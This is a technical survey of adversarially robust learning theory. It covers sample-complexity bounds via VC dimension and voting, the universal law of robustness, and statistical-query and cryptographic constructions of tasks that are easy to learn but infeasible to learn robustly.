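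Montasser and colleagues showed that the same is not true of robust error, even for a class of VC dimension 1. They count robust error by the original-label version. Their counterexample uses 300 photographs of horses, so different that the attacker cannot turn any two of them into the same altered picture. Every rule in the class labels all 300 originals correctly, but it has a blind spot next to exactly 100 of them, meaning an altered version that it gets wrong. The class contains one rule for each choice of 100 photographs, and no two rules share a blind spot. The VC dimension is 1 because labeling two inputs in all four ways would take one rule that gets both wrong and another that gets only the first wrong, and those two rules would share a blind spot.

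Now suppose the data come from only 200 of the photographs, and the learner isn't told which. One rule has all its blind spots next to the other 100, so its robust error is zero. A proper learner that has seen 100 examples can choose a rule with no blind spots next to those. But that rule's 100 blind spots must then be next to photographs the learner hasn't seen. There are 200 of these, and half belong to the data. On average, about 50 of the 200 photographs in the data are next to a blind spot, which is a robust error of 1/4.

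A learner with more examples would solve this particular task, so Montasser and colleagues combined versions of every size into one infinite class. This class still has VC dimension 1, but no proper learner can learn it robustly, however many examples it gets.

An improper learner can use a rule outside the class, such as one that answers "horse" for every input. This rule has no blind spots and is simpler than any rule in the class, so the counterexample alone does not show that robust classifiers must be complex. The complexity comes from the general method, which has to work for every class.

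### Voting, and why the vote works on new inputs

The same paper proves that every class of finite VC dimension is robustly learnable by an improper learner, whatever changes the attacker may make. The learner trains on many small groups of examples. For each group it picks a rule from the class that is right on every allowed version of every example in the group. (Adversarial training attempts the same for the whole training set.)

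The learner then combines these rules by boosting, which builds a majority vote in rounds. In each round, it gives a weight to every altered version of every training example, finds a rule whose weighted error is below 1/3, and raises the weights of the versions that this rule got wrong. Such a rule always exists. For some set of about v altered versions, any rule in the class that is right on all of them has a weighted error below 1/3, and the learner gets one by training robustly on the original examples behind those versions. There may be infinitely many altered versions, but the learner can treat two of them as one if all its candidate rules label them alike, which leaves a finite number. After enough rounds, at least 5/9 of the rules are right on each altered version, so the majority vote makes no robust errors on the training set.

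The proof uses sample compression to show that the vote also works on new inputs. A small random selection of the voting rules preserves the majority. About v training examples determine each rule, so a small part of the training set determines the whole vote, and the other examples act as a test set. If 100 of 100,000 training examples determine a vote that makes no robust errors on the full set, then its robust error on new inputs is at most about 1.2%, with 99% confidence.

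The number of rules in the vote depends on the dual VC dimension v\*, which swaps the roles of rules and inputs. It is the largest number of rules for which every combination of answers occurs on some input. The proof requires about v·v\*/η examples, up to logarithmic factors. For linear classifiers, v\* is about as large as v, but in some classes it is as large as 2^(v+1) − 1, which makes the bound exponential in v. For a VC dimension v of 20, v\* can be about 2.1 million, which makes v·v\* about 42 million.

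### Making an ordinary learner robust

The 2019 method requires a learner that can already fit small groups of examples robustly. *Reducing Adversarially Robust Learning to Non-Robust PAC Learning* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2020) removed this requirement. Its algorithm needs only black-box access to an ordinary learner and uses boosting in two nested loops. The inner loop runs the ordinary learner repeatedly on all the altered versions of a group of examples, until a vote among the resulting classifiers labels every version correctly. The outer loop combines these votes as before.

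The number of examples does not depend on how many changes the attacker can choose from. The number of calls to the ordinary learner grows with the square of the logarithm of the number of possible changes, and the paper proves that some dependence on the logarithm is unavoidable. If an attacker may change each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 photograph by up to 8 steps, there are up to 17³⁰⁷² allowed pictures, a number with about 3,800 digits. Its base-2 logarithm is about 12,600, which is about 160 million when squared.

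For photographs, a bigger obstacle than the number of calls is that the algorithm, as written, lists every altered version of every training example, so its running time and memory grow in proportion to the number of allowed changes. Instead of such a list, developers who use adversarial training have an attack that returns one adversarial example at a time. Montasser and colleagues show that with this kind of access, a reduction may need as many calls to the attack as there are allowed changes. They avoid needing that many calls if the ordinary learner is an online learner, which makes only a limited number of mistakes on any sequence of examples. The reduction also requires some rule in the class to have zero robust error, which is unlikely for photographs.

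### The exponential cost moves from data to computation

For seven years nobody knew whether robust learning could need exponentially many examples. Meanwhile, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Learning*, showed that VC dimension is the wrong measure of how many examples are needed against some attackers. If the attacker can replace any input with any other, only a rule that always gives the same answer can be robust, and one example shows which answer to give, however rich the class of rules is.

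They also found a weakness in adversarial training. In their construction, the attacker can reach each ambiguous input from either a positive or a negative input, and the safe label is the label of that starting input. A learner that knows everything the attacker can do needs no training examples. Adversarial training uses only what the attacker can do to the training examples, so it has no information about the safe labels of the other ambiguous inputs, and for any number of training examples there is an attacker that defeats it. The class in this construction has infinite VC dimension.

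*Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, February 2025) still described the best known bound as exponential. It achieved a bound linear in v by relaxing the goal, so that the learner only had to match the best rule against a slightly stronger attacker. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, August 2026) proved a linear bound without this relaxation. Its algorithm draws many random samples from the training set, fits a rule robustly to each, and takes a majority vote of the rules.

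A month later, *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) gave a short proof of the same bound for a similar vote. It also gave the best possible bound, of order v/η², for the case where no rule in the class is perfect. Both bounds match those for ordinary learning up to constant factors.

Their proof starts with a separate rule trained on each subset of the m examples. Suppose the rules trained without example i take a vote, and the vote is wrong on some altered version of that example. Then at least half of those rules are wrong on that version, while every rule trained with example i is right. So if a rule gets that version wrong, its subset must have left out example i. If the vote failed in this way for many examples, the rules' mistakes would reveal a lot about which subsets they came from. But rules from a class of VC dimension v can produce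 only a limited variety of answers. A counting argument shows that the vote can fail for at most 60v examples, whatever the attacker does. With v = 10 and 60,000 examples, that is at most 1%.

This is consistent with the Gaussian result, where robustness did require more data, because Hanneke and Shaeiri count the examples a learner needs to handle every distribution. For linear classifiers in 10,000 dimensions, that number is at least on the order of 10,000, with or without an attacker. The Gaussian task is a single easy distribution, on which even robust learning needs far fewer examples than that.

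The exponential factor has moved to the number of robust fits. Montasser proves that about v\* fits are enough, and that for some classes a learner with fewer than v\* fails however much data it has. In ordinary learning, by contrast, a vote of three rules achieves the best possible bound. These counts treat each robust fit as a single step, but none of the theorems about VC dimension limits how long that step takes, and for some tasks it may be infeasible.

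### The universal law of robustness

Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest that a vote of many rules and a very large model may help for the same reason, that both provide extra capacity, but they don't prove the two are equivalent. Fitting n examples should take only about n parameters, just as solving n equations takes n unknowns, yet deep networks often have far more parameters than training examples. Bubeck and Sellke propose that the extra parameters make a large model's fit smooth.

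The measure of smoothness here is the Lipschitz constant. For a model f that outputs a number, this is the steepest slope between any two inputs x and x′, or the largest value of |f(x) − f(x′)| divided by the distance between them. Suppose the sign of the output gives the label. If the output at x is 1 and the Lipschitz constant is 4, an attacker must move x by at least 1/4 to change the label.

"A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry" proves that a model with p parameters that fits n noisy examples in d dimensions must have a Lipschitz constant of order at least √(nd/p), up to logarithmic factors, when inputs have a typical length of 1. CIFAR-10 has n = 50,000 and d = 3,072, so nd is about 1.5 × 10⁸. With 50,000 parameters, just enough to fit the data, the formula gives 55. With 10⁷ parameters it gives 3.9, and with 1.5 × 10⁸ it gives 1.0. Fitting the data with a Lipschitz constant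 near 1 therefore takes about d times as many parameters as fitting the data alone.

The proof is easiest to follow when the labels are coin flips, 1 or −1. Suppose we choose one function with Lipschitz constant L before seeing the data. The theorem assumes isoperimetry, a form of concentration of measure. This means that the probability that such a function differs from its average by more than t is at most 2·exp(−dt²/(2cL²)) for some constant c. Gaussian inputs and points on a sphere, for example, satisfy this assumption. The function is then nearly always close to its average, so it can't often be 1 and often be −1. One of these values has a probability of at most about exp(−d/L²). Roughly half the examples have that label, so the probability that the function fits all n examples is at most about exp(−nd/L²).

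The theorem also assumes that the parameters are not astronomically large and that small changes in them change the output only slightly. Up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, a model with p parameters can then produce only about exp(p) noticeably different functions. The chance that at least one of them fits the data is at most about exp(p − nd/L²), which is negligible unless L² is at least about nd/p.

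Finally, the law applies only if the labels contain some noise and the model fits them more closely than the true rule does. Otherwise the true rule might be smooth and need few parameters. A developer can therefore avoid the law by stopping training before the model starts to fit the noise. Bubeck and Sellke point out that experiments had already shown that early stopping helps adversarial training. Compressing a large trained network into a small one does not avoid the law, since nearly the same bound applies to the small network.

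### A necessary condition that can be met uselessly

About nd parameters are also enough for a smooth fit. The model can store all n training inputs with their labels, output the right label at each stored input, and let the output fall smoothly to 0 at a distance of 1. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are nearly always more than 1 apart, so the stored inputs do not interfere with one another. But a new input is also nearly always more than 1 away from all of them, so the model outputs 0 and cannot classify it, even though the model satisfies the law.

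The law limits how small a model's Lipschitz constant can be. This constant is the model's steepest slope anywhere, and that slope may occur on inputs so rare that they barely affect robust error. Bubeck and Sellke note that a model can fit the data with an exponentially small average squared slope. They call the relation between their law and robust error on new inputs an open problem.

Later work has mostly tested the law's assumptions. The law began as a conjecture about two-layer networks with weights of any size. The 2021 theorem did not settle that conjecture because it limits the weights. The limit is necessary for three-layer networks. Bubeck and Sellke showed this by building one, with a very strange activation function, in which a single unbounded parameter selects among an enormous number of functions. Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary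 weights*, proved the original conjecture up to a logarithmic factor for networks made of linear pieces, including the common ReLU networks. In these networks the kinks between pieces cannot cancel one another, so enormous weights cannot combine to produce a smooth function.

The isoperimetry assumption matters more. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops it, but the bound on the slope for general bounded data is then only of order n^(1/d), as *Does Order Matter* (2026) reports. For CIFAR-10 that is 1.004, so the high dimension no longer forces a steep slope. Other papers have extended the law to settings closer to practice. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) covers classifiers, whose output jumps from one label to another, and again finds that a stable fit needs about nd parameters.

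The theorem's constants are another reason not to take the CIFAR-10 figures literally. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) extends the law to dependent samples and models with several outputs, and restates the original theorem with explicit constants. For a model with 10⁷ parameters on CIFAR-10, the resulting lower bound on the Lipschitz constant is less than 0.004, even under the most favourable assumptions. Two typical inputs with opposite labels are about 1.4 apart, and fitting just those two already requires a Lipschitz constant of about 1.4. The theorem describes how the necessary model size grows with the data, but it gives no usable threshold for a dataset of this size.

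Bubeck and Sellke compared their law with experiments, though they called the comparison highly speculative. Since images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels, they replaced d with an effective dimension of 15 to 150 for MNIST. The law then requires 10⁶ to 10⁷ parameters. In experiments by Madry's group, accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 2 × 10⁵ parameters and reached 95% at 3 × 10⁶. For ImageNet, the same reasoning gives 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters, while the robust networks of the time had at most 10⁹. Bubeck and Sellke suggested that robust ImageNet models might not exist yet simply because networks were too small.

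The later CIFAR-10 results only partly support this. Larger networks have generally been more robust, but Bartoldson and colleagues' smaller network showed that more training images can make up for fewer parameters.

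## Tasks that are easy to learn but infeasible to learn robustly

Even with enough data and a large enough model, a learner may take too long to find the right parameters. To support this explanation of adversarial examples, Bubeck and colleagues first proved that a shortage of data is an unlikely cause for many tasks. In May 2018 they constructed a task that is easy to learn but infeasible for a broad class of algorithms to learn robustly. In November, joined by Lee, they constructed a task meant to extend this result to every efficient algorithm, under a standard cryptographic assumption. The 2019 conference version of their work contains both tasks.

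### Few examples are enough when time is unlimited

Suppose a learner is given one task from a known family but isn't told which one. Every task in the family has a robust classifier, and the learner has a list of these classifiers. For each classifier, it counts the training examples that would be misclassified after some allowed change, and it picks the classifier with the lowest count.

The number of examples needed is easiest to calculate when the right classifier makes no robust errors. A classifier with a robust error above 1% has at most a 0.99ⁿ chance of making no robust errors on n examples. If the list has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ entries, the expected number of such classifiers that make no robust errors on the examples is at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰ × 0.99ⁿ, which is less than 1/10,000 when n is 70,000. Doubling the length of the list requires only about 69 more examples to keep the same bound.

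Bubeck and colleagues prove the general version, using the original-label definition of robust error. If the list has M classifiers and the right one has a robust error of at most δ, then the learner reaches a robust error of δ + δ′ with a number of examples of order

log M × (δ + δ′)/δ′²

This limits how much extra data the task with two Gaussian clouds can require. If every coordinate of the hidden vector θ is 1 or −1, there are 2ᵈ possible vectors, each with its own robust classifier. The logarithm of 2ᵈ is proportional to d, so O(d) examples are enough. If the coordinates can take other values, the learner can use a fine grid of directions, whose size is also exponential in d. Averaging the examples requires only about √d of them for this task, but the O(d) bound depends only on the number of candidates, so it holds regardless of the shape of the clouds or the amount of noise.

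The same argument works when each class is close to the output of some neural network that generates inputs. If the generator has w weights and ℓ layers, the number of examples needed is of order wℓ, up to a logarithmic factor. With 10 million weights and 20 layers, that is at least 200 million. The theorem rules out a need for exponentially many examples, but it doesn't show that the 50,000 photographs in CIFAR-10 are enough for a robust classifier. Hanneke and Shaeiri later strengthened this evidence with a bound that uses the VC dimension, which is never larger than the base-2 logarithm of M and can be finite even when the list is infinite.

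The difficulty is the learner's running time. No computer can check 2¹⁰⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰¹) classifiers one by one. Some families have a shortcut, such as averaging. Bubeck and colleagues looked for families without one.

### Learning from averages

Nobody knows how to prove outright that a learning task of this kind has no efficient algorithm. Theorists therefore either assume that some other problem is hard or consider only a restricted class of algorithms. For their first task, Bubeck and colleagues considered only algorithms in the statistical query model, which Michael Kearns introduced in the 1990s.

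In this model the algorithm gets its information from an oracle instead of from individual examples. It chooses a function of an input and its label, with values between 0 and 1, and the oracle returns the function's average over the whole distribution, with an error of at most τ. For example, an algorithm learning to detect spam might request the fraction of all messages that are spam and contain the word "refund". If the true answer is 0.12 and τ is 0.01, the oracle may return anything from 0.11 to 0.13. Someone with real data can simulate the oracle by averaging the function over roughly 1/τ² examples, in this case 10,000.

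Most learning algorithms have a version that works this way. *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (Reyzin, 2020) lists gradient descent, support vector machines, principal component analysis, k-means clustering and many others. Gradient descent has one because the gradient of the error is an average over the training examples. Adversarial training has one too, because each altered input depends only on the original input, its label and the model's current weights, so the algorithm still averages a function of single examples.

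The classic exception is learning parities. Suppose inputs are random strings of 100 bits, and the label is 1 if an unknown subset of the bits contains an odd number of ones. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible subsets, about 10³⁰, and the parities of different subsets are uncorrelated. If a function's values lie between −1 and 1, the squares of its correlations with all these parities therefore add up to at most 1, so it can have a correlation above 0.001 with at most a million of them. If τ is 0.001, the oracle can answer each query as if the labels were coin flips, and each answer eliminates at most a million subsets, so the algorithm would need about 10²⁴ queries. But an algorithm that sees the examples themselves can treat each one as a linear equation about which bits belong to the subset, and solve the equations by Gaussian elimination after little more than 100 examples.

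Bubeck and colleagues' proof uses the framework from *Statistical Algorithms and a Lower Bound for Detecting Planted Clique* (2012), which described Gaussian elimination as the only known algorithm that provably has no counterpart in the query model. Reyzin adds methods based on hashing and bucketing.

Lower bounds on statistical queries do not strictly apply to neural network training. Developers compute each gradient from a small batch of examples, which can reveal details that an average over the whole distribution hides. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* that what gradient descent can learn depends on the batch size and the rounding error in the gradients. If the rounding error is 0.001, gradient descent with batches of fewer than 125 examples can imitate any efficient learning algorithm, including Gaussian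 elimination. With batches of many millions, it can do no more than statistical queries can. The imitation requires a network designed so that its gradient steps carry out the other algorithm. Ordinary image classifiers are not designed this way, so the lower bounds are still good evidence about how training behaves in practice.

### Classes that differ only in hidden directions

The May 2018 task hides the difference between two classes from anyone who looks only at averages. This is possible because very different distributions can share many moments, which are the averages of t, t², t³ and so on.

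For example, let one variable be 1 or −1 with equal probability. Its first three moments are 0, 1 and 0, the same as for a standard Gaussian. Let another be 0 with probability 2/3, and √3 or −√3 with probability 1/6 each. Its first three moments are the same. No query about these moments can distinguish the two variables, although anyone who sees a single value can tell which variable it came from. Distributions on more points can match more moments. One distribution on 10 points and another on 11 can both match the first 19 moments of a Gaussian without sharing any points. The points are the zeros of two consecutive Hermite polynomials, up to scaling. When two distributions match m moments in this way, the gap between their points is of order 1/√m. Bubeck and colleagues then blur each point into a narrow bump, about 1/m wide.

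Each input in the task is a vector with d coordinates. In this space, k perpendicular directions are chosen at random and kept secret. Along each one, inputs from class 0 follow one of the two bumpy distributions and inputs from class 1 follow the other. In every other direction, both classes are Gaussian. When k is 1, the data form a stack of thin parallel layers, which researchers call Gaussian pancakes.

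Someone who knows the hidden directions can classify robustly by measuring the input along each direction, noting which class has the nearer bump, and taking a majority vote. To change the result, an attacker has to move the input across the gap in many directions at once, a total distance of order √(k/m). By making k larger than m, Bubeck and colleagues can make this distance any constant, or let it grow with d, roughly as √(log d). The inputs have a length of about √d, so the tolerated change is still small in comparison. The number of nearly perpendicular choices for the hidden directions is at most exponential in d, so by the theorem about lists, O(d) examples are enough to learn a robust classifier.

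The task so far is hard to learn even without an attacker, so Bubeck and colleagues make ordinary learning easy by adding a coordinate that is 0 for class 0 and a small number ρ for class 1. A linear classifier learns to use it very quickly. But an attacker who can move inputs by slightly more than ρ can set this coordinate to 0 for both classes, and the task's designer can make ρ as small as they like.

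Against such an attacker, any statistical query algorithm needs at least 2^(dᶜ) queries to learn a robust classifier, for some constant c > 0. This holds even if the oracle's errors are exponentially small, a precision that no dataset of polynomial size could provide.

The proof follows the same plan as the count for parities. There are exponentially many choices for the hidden directions that are nearly perpendicular to one another, since two random directions in 10,000 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.01. What matters is how much two versions of the task, with different hidden directions, resemble each other in the way they depart from a plain Gaussian. Bubeck and colleagues measure this by

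χ(D₁, D₂) = ∫ P₁(x)P₂(x)/P(x) dx − 1

where P₁ and P₂ are the densities of the two versions and P is the density of the Gaussian. For a single hidden direction, this can be written as a sum in which the j-th term contains the j-th power of the cosine. Because the first m moments match, the first m terms are zero, and what remains is of the order of the cosine to the power m + 1. With a cosine of 0.01 and 19 matching moments, the power is 10⁻⁴⁰. For k directions the calculation is longer, but the correlation is still tiny.

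The different versions are nearly uncorrelated, so any one query can detect the departure from a Gaussian for only a tiny fraction of them. For the rest, the oracle can answer as if both classes were the same Gaussian. An algorithm that makes fewer than exponentially many queries therefore almost certainly learns nothing about the hidden directions.

### Whether other algorithms do better

Bubeck and colleagues believed that their task was hard for every algorithm. They pointed out that the only problems known to need exponentially many queries but still have an efficient solution involved linear equations over finite fields, as parities do. They also considered nearest-neighbour classifiers, which fall outside the query model because they compare a new input with individual stored examples. These would probably fail too, since an input's distances to the examples in one class have almost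 the same distribution as its distances to those in the other.

Another exception appeared within three years. Suppose the layers are infinitely thin and lie at whole numbers along a single hidden direction v. Any d + 1 inputs in d dimensions satisfy a linear relation, and a computer can calculate its coefficients. The positions of those inputs along v satisfy the same relation and are all whole numbers, so LLL, a method for finding short vectors in a lattice (a regular grid of points), can recover them. Solving linear equations then gives v. Diakonikolas and Kane (2021), in *Non-Gaussian Component Analysis via Lattice Basis Reduction*, extended this to layers whose thickness is exponentially small in d, using only 2d examples.

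The method does not solve the May 2018 task, where the layers are much thicker, with a width of about 1/m, where m is only a small power of d. *Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering* (2021), which independently found a similar algorithm, draws the same distinction between its thin layers and the thick ones in the known hard cases. But *SQ Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis with Weaker Assumptions* (2024) proves a strong query bound that also covers infinitely thin layers, where LLL succeeds. A query bound alone is therefore weaker evidence of real difficulty than it seemed in 2018.

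Cryptography provides better evidence that the task is hard when the layers are thick. In *Continuous LWE*, Bruna, Regev and colleagues (2020) studied a close relative of the task, in which the layers are equally spaced instead of lying at the zeros of a Hermite polynomial. They proved that any efficient algorithm for telling these layers from a plain Gaussian would give an efficient quantum algorithm for approximating certain lattice problems, such as estimating the length of a lattice's shortest vector, even in the worst case. Cryptographers believe that this is infeasible, and many encryption schemes rely on that belief. The proof also extends to several hidden directions, which the robust version needs to keep the classes well apart. Bruna and colleagues present their result as an answer to a question Bubeck and colleagues had left open, whether the difficulty extends beyond statistical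 queries.

The proof also requires the gaps between layers to be at most about 1/√d. Bruna and colleagues show that if the gaps are much wider, a simple calculation with the covariance of the data finds the hidden direction faster. According to *Cryptographic Hardness of Score Estimation* (2024), Gupte and colleagues later showed that Gaussian pancakes are hard if learning with errors is hard. Much lattice cryptography is based on learning with errors, the problem of solving linear equations that contain small errors.

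### A label followed by a pseudorandom string

The November 2018 task is simpler, and its proof takes only a few lines. Degwekar and colleagues describe it most clearly. An input from class 0 is a 0 followed by the output of a pseudorandom generator, and an input from class 1 is a 1 followed by random bits. An ordinary learner only has to learn that the first bit is the label, but the attacker overwrites that bit with a 0.

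Suppose the generator stretches seeds of 128 bits into outputs of 256 bits. There are at most 2¹²⁸ outputs among the 2²⁵⁶ possible strings. Fewer than 2¹⁰² strings lie within 20 flips of any given output, so at most 2²³⁰ lie within 20 flips of some output. A random string is therefore this close to an output with probability below 2⁻²⁶, or about one in 67 million.

As in the earlier pseudorandom task, a slow robust classifier exists. It ignores the first bit, compares the rest of the string with the outputs of all 2¹²⁸ seeds, and answers 0 if any output is within 10 bit flips of it. An attacker who can flip 10 bits almost never defeats it, because that would require a random string within 20 flips of an output.

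Suppose an efficient learner could find a classifier that is right 99% of the time even when the attacker overwrites the first bit. Anyone could then use the learner to test whether a 256-bit string z came from the generator. They would make a training set by running the generator on random seeds and putting a 0 in front of each output, then putting a 1 in front of random strings. They would train a classifier on this set, put a 0 in front of z, and classify the result.

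If z came from the generator, this is an ordinary input from class 0, and the classifier answers 0 with probability at least 99%. If z is random, it is an input from class 1 whose first bit the attacker has overwritten, and the classifier answers 1 with probability at least 99%. The test would therefore be efficient and have an advantage of at least 0.98, which is impossible against a pseudorandom generator.

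With an ordinary generator, though, no efficient robust classifier exists to be learned. To make learning the only obstacle, Bubeck and colleagues needed a generator with a trapdoor, a secret key that makes its outputs easy to recognise. A robust classifier with the key built in could then run quickly, but a learner that sees only examples could not feasibly find the key.

### How the trapdoor works, and where it fails

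They used the Blum, Blum and Shub generator, which repeatedly squares a number and takes the remainder after division by N, the product of two secret primes. In the version that Degwekar and colleagues describe, each number in the sequence except the last still contributes one bit, which is 1 if the number is odd. The last number appears in full.

In the earlier example with N = 77, the sequence was 4, 16, 25, 9, and the output would be 0, 0, 1 and then the number 9. Someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can run the sequence backwards. The square roots of 9 modulo 77 are 3, 25, 52 and 74, but only 25 is itself a square modulo 77. So the number before 9 was 25, which is odd and matches the 1 in the output. Two more steps back give 16 and 4, which are even and match the two zeros.

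If the string is random, the last number has a suitable square root only about a quarter of the time, and even then each of the other bits matches only by chance, so a random string almost never passes a check of hundreds of bits. Without the two primes, finding the square roots is as hard as factoring N. The proof that the outputs look random relies on the quadratic residuosity assumption, which is that no efficient algorithm without the primes can tell squares modulo N from certain non-squares.

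Each N gives a different task, with the two prime factors of N as the key. The number of tasks is at most exponential in the length of the key, so by the theorem about lists, a learner with unlimited time needs only about as many examples as the key has bits.

The last number is the weak point. If the attacker flips a few of the single bits, the holder of the key can still reconstruct the sequence and see that nearly all the single bits match it. But if the attacker flips one bit of the last number, the reconstruction starts from the wrong value and produces the wrong sequence. The classifier can recover the original number only by trying every possible correction. For a last number of 2,048 bits, there are 2,049 possibilities if the attacker can flip at most one bit, about 2.1 million for at most two, and more than 10²⁶ for at most ten. The search takes polynomial time for any fixed number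 of flips, but the exponent grows with that number.

The slow classifier, which compares the input with every possible output, can withstand changes to a constant fraction of the bits. Bubeck and colleagues originally claimed the same of the efficient classifier, but Degwekar and Vaikuntanathan noticed that the argument did not carry over, and Bubeck and colleagues acknowledge the gap in their 2019 version. Degwekar and colleagues could not find a better way to use the primes. Even if an attacker only deletes the last number, it was a long-standing open question in number theory whether knowing the primes helps to recognise the output.

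Encoding the string with an error-correcting code fixes the construction. This also resolves a question raised in the May 2018 paper: whether robust learning must become easy once the classes are far enough apart. Under the cryptographic assumption, it can remain hard even when the classes are about as far apart as possible.

### Artificial tasks and real photographs

Bubeck and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples may be "an unavoidable byproduct of computational limitations of learning algorithms". Their tasks reproduce the situation that puzzled researchers in 2018, in which ordinary learning is easy, a robust classifier exists, and a modest number of examples would identify it, but every practical method fails to find it. Before these results, one could reasonably think that any task with the first three properties had an efficient robust learner yet to be discovered.

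An obvious objection is that nobody would meet these tasks outside a proof. In both, the designer takes a problem that is infeasible to learn at all and attaches the answer where the attacker can erase it. Erasing the answer leaves the learner with the original hard problem. Photographs might have a milder version of this structure if networks rely on faint patterns that predict the label and an attacker can change these patterns without changing what a person sees. But learning from the remaining, sturdier features would also have to be infeasible, and the theorems give no reason to believe that about photographs.

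Results on CIFAR-10 since 2018 suggest that it does not closely resemble the constructed tasks. In those tasks, no efficient learner does noticeably better than guessing once the attacker has erased the answer. On CIFAR-10, guessing gives 10% accuracy, and the best robust model reaches about 75% under attack. A real task could still be partly hard in this way. If a tenth of its inputs came from one of the constructed tasks and the rest from an easy one, an efficient learner could reach about 95% robust accuracy but no more. The remaining gap between networks and people could in principle come from such inputs, although researchers have no direct evidence that it does.

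The theorems also concern learners that must handle every task in a family, whatever the hidden directions or pair of primes. A developer working on photographs faces one distribution and can build knowledge of it into the method. Human vision does not settle whether this makes robust learning feasible, because people start learning with a visual system that evolved over hundreds of millions of years.

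Bubeck and colleagues said the most important open question for their thesis was whether a similar result holds for natural distributions, and noted that researchers don't agree on what a natural distribution of images is. Degwekar and colleagues doubt that such a result holds, because a natural task that is easy to learn but infeasible to learn robustly would be a new source of cryptography.

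## What a hard robust-learning task would imply for cryptography

Degwekar and colleagues built tasks that are infeasible to learn robustly. They relied on weaker assumptions than Bubeck and colleagues had, and allowed attackers to flip many more bits. They also proved a converse, that anyone who finds such a task can build cryptography from it.

### A label inside a codeword

Degwekar and colleagues repaired the earlier pseudorandom task with an error-correcting code, and they also combined such a code with a pseudorandom function. Anyone with the key k can easily compute a pseudorandom function F_k, but its values look like independent coin flips to any efficient algorithm without the key. Even after seeing a million values, the algorithm cannot predict the next one noticeably better than by guessing. Cryptographers can build such functions from any one-way function.

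To make an example, the designer picks a random string x and computes the bit F_k(x). The designer then encodes x followed by F_k(x) for class 0, or x followed by the opposite bit for class 1, and puts the label in front of the codeword. An ordinary learner therefore only has to read the first bit.

Suppose x has 128 bits, and the code turns x and the bit after it into 8,000 bits and can correct any 1,000 flips. An attacker with 1,000 flips can overwrite the label in the first bit and damage the codeword. Someone with the key ignores the first bit, decodes the rest, and checks whether the bit after x equals F_k(x). This classifier is efficient and always right. Even if the attacker only overwrites the label, a learner without the key would have to predict F_k at an x it has never seen, so it can only guess.

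The theorem covers attackers who flip up to an eighth of the bits. Better codes raise this to nearly a quarter, and Degwekar and colleagues sketch a version that gets close to half, where an attacker could replace the whole string with random bits. The only assumption is that one-way functions exist. But the task is as artificial as the earlier one, with an answer that the attacker can erase.

### Noisy parities

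Another of their tasks avoids this weakness. It uses learning parity with noise, a problem about a secret string s of n bits. For each of m random subsets of the positions in s, one bit records whether s has an odd number of ones there. A few of these m bits are then flipped. The assumption is that no efficient algorithm can distinguish the result from random bits, even if it knows the subsets. In symbols, (A, sA + e) is computationally indistinguishable from (A, r), where A is a random n × m matrix of bits, the ones in e mark the flipped bits, r is a random string, and all arithmetic is modulo 2.

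Without the flips, Gaussian elimination would recover s. But with 1,000 unknown bits and 5% of the records wrong, the probability that 1,000 randomly chosen equations are all correct is about 5 × 10⁻²³.

The classification task uses a linear code, which is the set of all strings that pass a list of parity checks. Each check requires an even number of ones among certain positions. Class 0 consists of random codewords, and class 1 consists of random codewords with every bit flipped. The examples don't need an attached label, because an ordinary learner can work out the code from them by Gaussian elimination. The learner can also generate new examples, since adding codewords modulo 2 gives another codeword. In the code-based task, by contrast, making a new example requires the key.

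The designer plants a secret in the list of checks. Half of the checks are random. Each check in the other half starts out sparse, covering a small, odd number of positions, and the designer disguises it by adding a random combination of the random checks. Under the assumption, a disguised sparse check looks just like a random one.

Someone who knows the sparse checks can classify robustly. A codeword passes all of them, and a codeword with every bit flipped fails all of them, because each check covers an odd number of positions. For example, with strings of 8 million bits and a million sparse checks that each cover 331 positions, with overwhelming probability no position appears in more than 331 checks. An attacker who flips 1,000 bits can therefore reverse at most 331,000 of the million results, so a majority vote still gives the right class. In general, this classifier tolerates on the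 order of √m flips in strings of m bits.

The attacker can defeat every efficient learner by flipping only 331 random positions. Without the sparse checks, the code looks random, and a noisy codeword of a random code looks like a random string. Flipping every bit of a random string gives another random string, so the two classes look the same.

In this task the attack itself creates the difficulty, so it is a better model of adversarial examples than a task with an erasable label. But random noise is enough to ruin every learned classifier here, while image networks usually tolerate random noise of the same size as an adversarial change. Degwekar and colleagues also give a version based on learning with errors, in which the attacker shifts every coordinate slightly instead of flipping a few bits.

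### Tasks where every robust classifier is too slow

In both of these tasks, an efficient robust classifier exists but the learner cannot find it. To build a task with no such classifier, Degwekar and colleagues replaced F_k in the code-based task with a function g that no efficient algorithm can compute noticeably better than by guessing. Once the attacker has overwritten the label, a classifier with unlimited time can still decode the string and compute g(x), but an efficient one cannot do noticeably better than guessing. This result needs no unproven assumption, because a counting argument shows that a random function is almost certainly this hard.

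However, nobody can efficiently generate examples for this task, since that also requires computing g. The designer can avoid this by using a one-way permutation f, which is a one-way function that maps n-bit strings one-to-one to n-bit strings. Such a function can have a hard-core bit b(x), which is easy to compute from x but infeasible to predict from f(x). The designer picks x first and encodes f(x) followed by b(x) or its opposite. Generating examples is then easy, but classifying them after an attack requires predicting b(x) from f(x).

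The parity task also has a version of this kind, in which the attacker flips a tenth of the bits. A classifier with unlimited time can still find the nearest codeword. Degwekar and colleagues assume that decoding at this noise level is infeasible even with a short set of notes about the code, written by a helper with unlimited time. An efficient robust classifier would be such a set of notes, so under this assumption none exists.

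### From a hard task to a one-way function

Degwekar and colleagues prove the converse, that one-way functions must exist if a family of two-class tasks meets two conditions. First, each task has an efficient classifier that labels at least 90% of examples correctly whatever allowed changes the attacker makes. Second, a single efficient attacker can alter examples so that no efficient learner labels more than 60% of them correctly.

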